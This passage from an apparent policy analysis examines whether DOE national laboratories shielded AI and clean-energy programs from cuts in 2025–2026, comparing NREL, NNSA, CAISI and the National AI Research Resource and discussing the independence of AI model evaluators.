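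The National Energy Technology Laboratory is a useful test because the government runs it directly. On February 14, 2025, DOE fired about 55 of the laboratory's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, in a midnight email. They made up about 4 percent of its roughly 1,400 researchers and support staff. On March 13, a federal judge ordered the government to reverse the firings, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025). DOE could not have fired scientists at the other 16 laboratories this way, because it does not employ them.

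Contractor employment protected laboratory staff from orders aimed at federal workers, but not from layoffs when funding fell. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, cut 114 positions in May 2025 and another 134 on February 9, 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The Spokesman-Review puts NREL's workforce at nearly 4,000, so the two rounds came to roughly 6 percent of staff. The May round alone was about 3 percent, not far below the share that the government-run laboratory had tried to fire three months earlier.

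The laboratories also need federal staff to send them that money. About half of the DOE field lawyers who handle contracts and oversee the laboratories have left, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It warns that the loss of experienced program managers could delay funds or direct them to the wrong work. Even a laboratory that kept all its scientists could lose months waiting for DOE to process a payment.

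### Equipment, broad accounts and nuclear knowledge

Each new administration can use the supercomputers already at the laboratories, and the laboratories keep ordering more. In July 2026, NNSA presented plans for two at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

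However, equipment doesn't protect a particular line of research for long. Brookhaven closed its best-known machine, a collider for heavy atomic nuclei, earlier in 2026. MacGowan (2026), in *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*, reports that the closure was one reason for the layoffs that July, which left the laboratory with about 2,950 employees.

A new administration may also value a laboratory's site more than its research. *Trump plans AI data center on NREL land near Boulder* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Trump administration considered putting a private AI data center and power plant on the laboratory's land. DOE chose four other sites in July.

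Broad budget accounts helped AI and hurt NREL. In its instructions for 2026, Congress did not tell DOE how much to give each laboratory, so DOE could favor Genesis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when DOE moved money away from its core clean-energy programs in 2025, vehicles, hydrogen, solar, wind and buildings were among the fields that lost money, while geothermal and water power were among those that gained.

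*DOE labs eye 3,000 job cuts over Trump funding rollbacks* (Marshall, 2025) reports that, because of the shifted funds, more than a third of the layoffs laboratory officials were considering that July could come at NREL. A broad account therefore protects the programs that DOE's leaders want to keep but leaves the others vulnerable to cuts.

The argument from nuclear knowledge is stronger. No company or civilian agency could easily replace NNSA's weapons specialists, and NNSA was still evaluating Claude in February 2026, more than a year into Trump's term. But this knowledge did not stop Trump from dropping the public mandate four months later, or keep NNSA from losing some of its federal nuclear engineers.

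Rare expertise also protects a program only if the president wants to use it. DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman from Colorado, credits NREL's innovations with helping to cut the cost of solar energy by 99.6 percent, but that record did little to protect the laboratory under an administration that wanted to stop funding solar research. The weapons laboratories are in a different position because every president who keeps a nuclear arsenal needs them, regardless of their views on AI testing.

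### Support in Congress

Laboratory computing has support in both parties. When Jefferson Lab in Virginia broke ground on a new data center on June 12, 2026, the participants included Governor Abigail Spanberger, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Bobby Scott, all Democrats, and Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican. Gil joined them, according to *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on powerful new computing center* (Cox, 2026). Politicians risk little by attending a ceremony, though, so budget votes are better evidence of their support.

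The best example is NREL's 2026 budget. The administration proposed a 72 percent cut, which the Federation of American Scientists expected to cost the laboratory up to a third of its staff. Congress instead cut 10 percent from the DOE renewable energy office that provides much of the laboratory's money, according to Taylor and McKenzie in *Layoffs hit National Laboratory of the Rockies*. The laboratory then laid off about 3 percent of its staff. The president disliked renewable energy, the laboratory's main subject, and Congress almost certainly prevented much deeper cuts there.

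The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, laid off more than 130 people 25 days after Congress passed the budget, which also redirected $1.15 billion in older infrastructure money to the renewable energy office's work. A laboratory spokesperson attributed the layoffs to existing and expected funding and to "alignment with DOE priorities," according to CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026). DOE's choices may therefore have mattered as much as the size of the appropriation.

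Colorado's Democrats protested without success. DeGette pointed out that Trump had declared critical minerals a national priority only a month earlier, and argued that NREL was the only laboratory that could meet that priority. This was an exaggeration, since Brookhaven is also working on rare earth elements, but it was a sensible way to defend a laboratory to an administration that disliked solar power.

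The subject of the research seems to have mattered more than the state. Colorado and New Mexico both had two Democratic senators in 2026. In July, five months after the Colorado layoffs, New Mexico's Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories won the lead role on 13 Genesis projects, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

Congress has also protected some federal employees who don't work at laboratories. During the October 2025 shutdown, DOE sent layoff notices to staff in several headquarters offices, affecting an estimated 187 people. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 canceled the notices. Support from a laboratory state did not save FASST. Joe Manchin's West Virginia has part of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, but his committee removed the $12 billion from the FASST bill.

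### Competition with China, company interest and weak legal foundations

Perhaps laboratory AI survived simply because both administrations wanted to beat China. Manchin cited competition with China in support of FASST, and Gil did the same for Genesis. Axios described the administration's earlier opposition to guardrails as part of "a bid to beat China." If this rivalry were the main cause, AI programs outside the laboratories should also have survived, and the two best-known programs outside them did survive.

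Companies also wanted to work with the laboratories. In July 2026 Argonne asked industry for advice on a national AI center with 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investors would provide most of the money and that Nvidia had signed on as the anchor partner. Private funding makes the work cheaper for the government, and the partnership gives a powerful company a reason to defend it.

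Company interest can't be the whole explanation, though. Leading energy companies took part in DOE's Biden-era demonstration programs much more than in those under the 2009 stimulus law, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Trump administration still dismantled the offices that ran the Biden-era programs.

A third explanation is that FASST was easy to replace because it had no law or budget of its own. This accounts well for the name's disappearance, since DOE had no FASST contracts to cancel and a new administration could present similar work as its own idea. But it doesn't explain why the research continued, and a law might not have saved the program anyway.

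Congress created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in 2021 to help companies build the first large plants to use a new technology. The office had bipartisan support, according to Latitude Media, but it had lost 84 percent of its staff by June 2025 and was missing from DOE's new organization chart that November.

The DOE office kept its legal duties but lost most of the people who could carry them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* reports that an estimated 40 employees remained to manage about 100 projects and a $27 billion portfolio. Everyone hired to assess project costs independently was gone, according to an account of GAO's findings from Senator Heinrich's office. NNSA, by contrast, kept much of its ability to test AI models even after losing its public mandate to do so.

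### Comparing housing with political favor

One way to separate the laboratories' effect from the president's preferences is to compare favored and unfavored programs inside and outside the laboratories. The administration's stated priorities are a better guide to which programs it favored than survival is, because defining favored programs as those that survived would make the comparison circular. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supported AI research and testing, while its 2026 budget request would have ended separate funding for solar, wind and hydrogen research.

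| | AI, in favor | Clean energy, out of favor |
|---|---|---|
| Inside DOE's laboratories | AI research: laboratories lead 87 of the first 278 Genesis projects, and Congress provided $150 million for DOE's AI work in 2025 | Former NREL: 248 positions cut in two rounds, at a laboratory of nearly 4,000 people |
| Outside DOE's laboratories | CAISI: about $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027. National AI Research Resource: $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center | Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations: 84 percent of staff gone by June 2025, and the office abolished that November |

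The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, under Biden. It gives researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions access to computers they could not otherwise afford. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the National Science Foundation chose to make it permanent, as Trump's AI Action Plan had proposed. In September the foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center the $35 million award to run the new operations center (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

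The award is only $7 million a year, and it pays more for organization and services than for computers. But according to NSF, the program had grown from more than 500 research projects before the competition for the award closed in February to more than 800 by September. It also had over 25 private partners. The administration was asking Congress at the time to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

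CAISI also did better than its parent agency. NIST (2026) planned to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, although Trump had requested a deep cut to the agency as a whole. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to House appropriators for more money, puts the current budget at $10 million, while IFP puts it at $15 million and considers even that too little for the center's work.

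The center has also found political backing without a laboratory in its sponsor's district. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser told Representative Jay Obernolte that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources," according to FedScoop. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

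Political favor predicts whether a program grew or shrank better than being housed in a laboratory does. In both rows of the table, AI gained and clean energy lost. In its budget requests for 2027, the administration likewise tried to protect AI at DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation while cutting much of their other science.

Unfavored programs seem to have fared less badly when they were housed in laboratories. NREL lost about 6 percent of its staff to layoffs and still exists, while the demonstrations office lost more than four-fifths of its staff and was then dropped from the department. The difference may have other causes, however.

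### What can so few cases show?

Five programs are too few to measure how much being housed in a laboratory helps. They do show that it isn't enough to prevent cuts, since NREL is a laboratory and was still cut, and that AI programs can survive outside the laboratories. The comparison also has several other weaknesses.

The demonstrations office and NREL differed in more than their location. The office was only a few years old, paid for very large commercial projects and had recently hired many people from industry. Some Biden-era recruits to DOE's infrastructure offices worked remotely and left when Trump ended that arrangement. NREL was decades old and did research that Congress had supported under presidents of both parties. A new office inside a laboratory might have lost a large share of its staff too.

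The figures also measure different things. The 84 percent includes everyone who left, mostly people who accepted the offer to resign. NREL's 6 percent includes only announced cuts, so the laboratory may have lost other people who quit and were not replaced.

The AI programs that survived outside DOE's laboratories weren't run by them but did get some help from them. DOE kept its Summit supercomputer running partly for the National AI Research Resource pilot, and laboratory experts help CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. The San Diego center belongs to a university, so its staff, like Oak Ridge's, aren't federal employees.

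Trump supported nuclear energy, but DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy still lost nearly a third of its staff by June 2025, as did the fossil energy office, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the nuclear office's loss may only have reversed an earlier increase, since DOE employees had moved there before the inauguration in the hope of being safer. Even so, working on something the president liked did not keep federal staff in their jobs. These losses are better evidence for the value of contractor employment than the collapse of the demonstrations office, because the administration wanted to close that office.

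### The best arguments on each side

The best argument that being housed in laboratories made a difference comes from the ten months between Trump's inauguration and the Genesis order. FASST had failed, DOE headquarters was losing staff, and the administration was proposing deep cuts to the laboratories. Yet Bracken reports in *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more* that AI work was "continuing unabated" at some laboratories, according to technology managers at two of them. Managers have reasons to sound confident, but later events support their account.

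DOE then announced its first Genesis awards only 16 days after the order. It could not have moved that fast if the people doing the work had been in an office that had lost most of its staff. On this view, the new program came from Trump's interest in AI, but trained people and working machines were ready for it because they were in the laboratories.

The best argument that being housed in laboratories didn't make the difference is that AI programs elsewhere survived the same ten months. CAISI continued even though NIST lost 15 percent of its staff, and the National AI Research Resource kept adding projects. Laboratory AI also had political support early, because Trump signed an order promoting American leadership in AI three days after taking office. NREL shrank even though it had contractor employees, specialized equipment, rare expertise and defenders in Congress.

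The second argument is more convincing about money and growth, while the first is more convincing about staff. Trump would probably have started some large AI program for science no matter where the government's experts worked. But if laboratory scientists had been federal employees, many would probably have taken the resignation offer in 2025, as engineers and physical scientists at DOE did. AI specialists might have been especially likely to leave, since companies were already offering them much higher pay.

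Few scholars or former officials have directly addressed whether housing the programs in laboratories made the difference, but several have argued about parts of the question. The Federation of American Scientists, in its analyses of DOE's losses, gives federal career staff much of the credit for continuity between presidents. Nearly 90 percent of the staff who left DOE under the second Trump administration were career employees. The federation's work draws partly on accounts from former DOE staff, who know the department well but may naturally think their own jobs were important.

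Robert Rosner, the former Argonne director, also puts less weight on the laboratories' legal form. His criticism of DOE's reorganization suggests that bipartisan support for basic research is what protects the laboratories. If so, their contracts won't help much once that support is gone. DOE's *2024 corporate overview* praises contractor operation, which puts it closer to the view that legal form matters, but DOE isn't a neutral judge because it designed and supervises that system.

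### Does a program keep its independence if it adopts new priorities?

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette calls the National Energy Technology Laboratory a "shape shifter" that has adapted to new problems and political priorities for a century. Adapting this way can help an institution survive, but it may not save any particular program. The laboratory in Colorado has removed "renewable energy" from its name and now advertises its work on the Genesis Mission, but its survival did not protect solar researchers from being laid off.

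The laboratories were never free to choose their own missions, so a fairer test of their independence is whether their scientists can choose their methods, report their findings and give the administration unwelcome advice.

AI researchers have had to change very little, because Genesis adopted most of the technical plan they already had. Scientists who model the Earth and its environment face a much harder choice, because Trump's 2027 budget request would give them far less money and direct what remains toward AI. If they switch subjects to keep their jobs, DOE will lose their current research even though it keeps them on staff.

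Independence matters most for testing AI models, because an evaluator may have to report that a product the government wants to use is dangerous. CAISI has survived and may get more money, but outsiders now have less reason to trust that it reaches its conclusions independently. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

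A laboratory might resist this kind of pressure somewhat better, because its scientists work for a contractor and the White House can't simply dismiss them. But the contractor depends on DOE for its contract and most of its money, and a presidential appointee runs NNSA. Interference would also be harder to detect in tests of AI models for nuclear risks, because those tests are secret. If DOE published a laboratory evaluation that contradicted the administration, that would be strong evidence of independence. NNSA's tests of Claude can't provide such evidence while the results stay secret.
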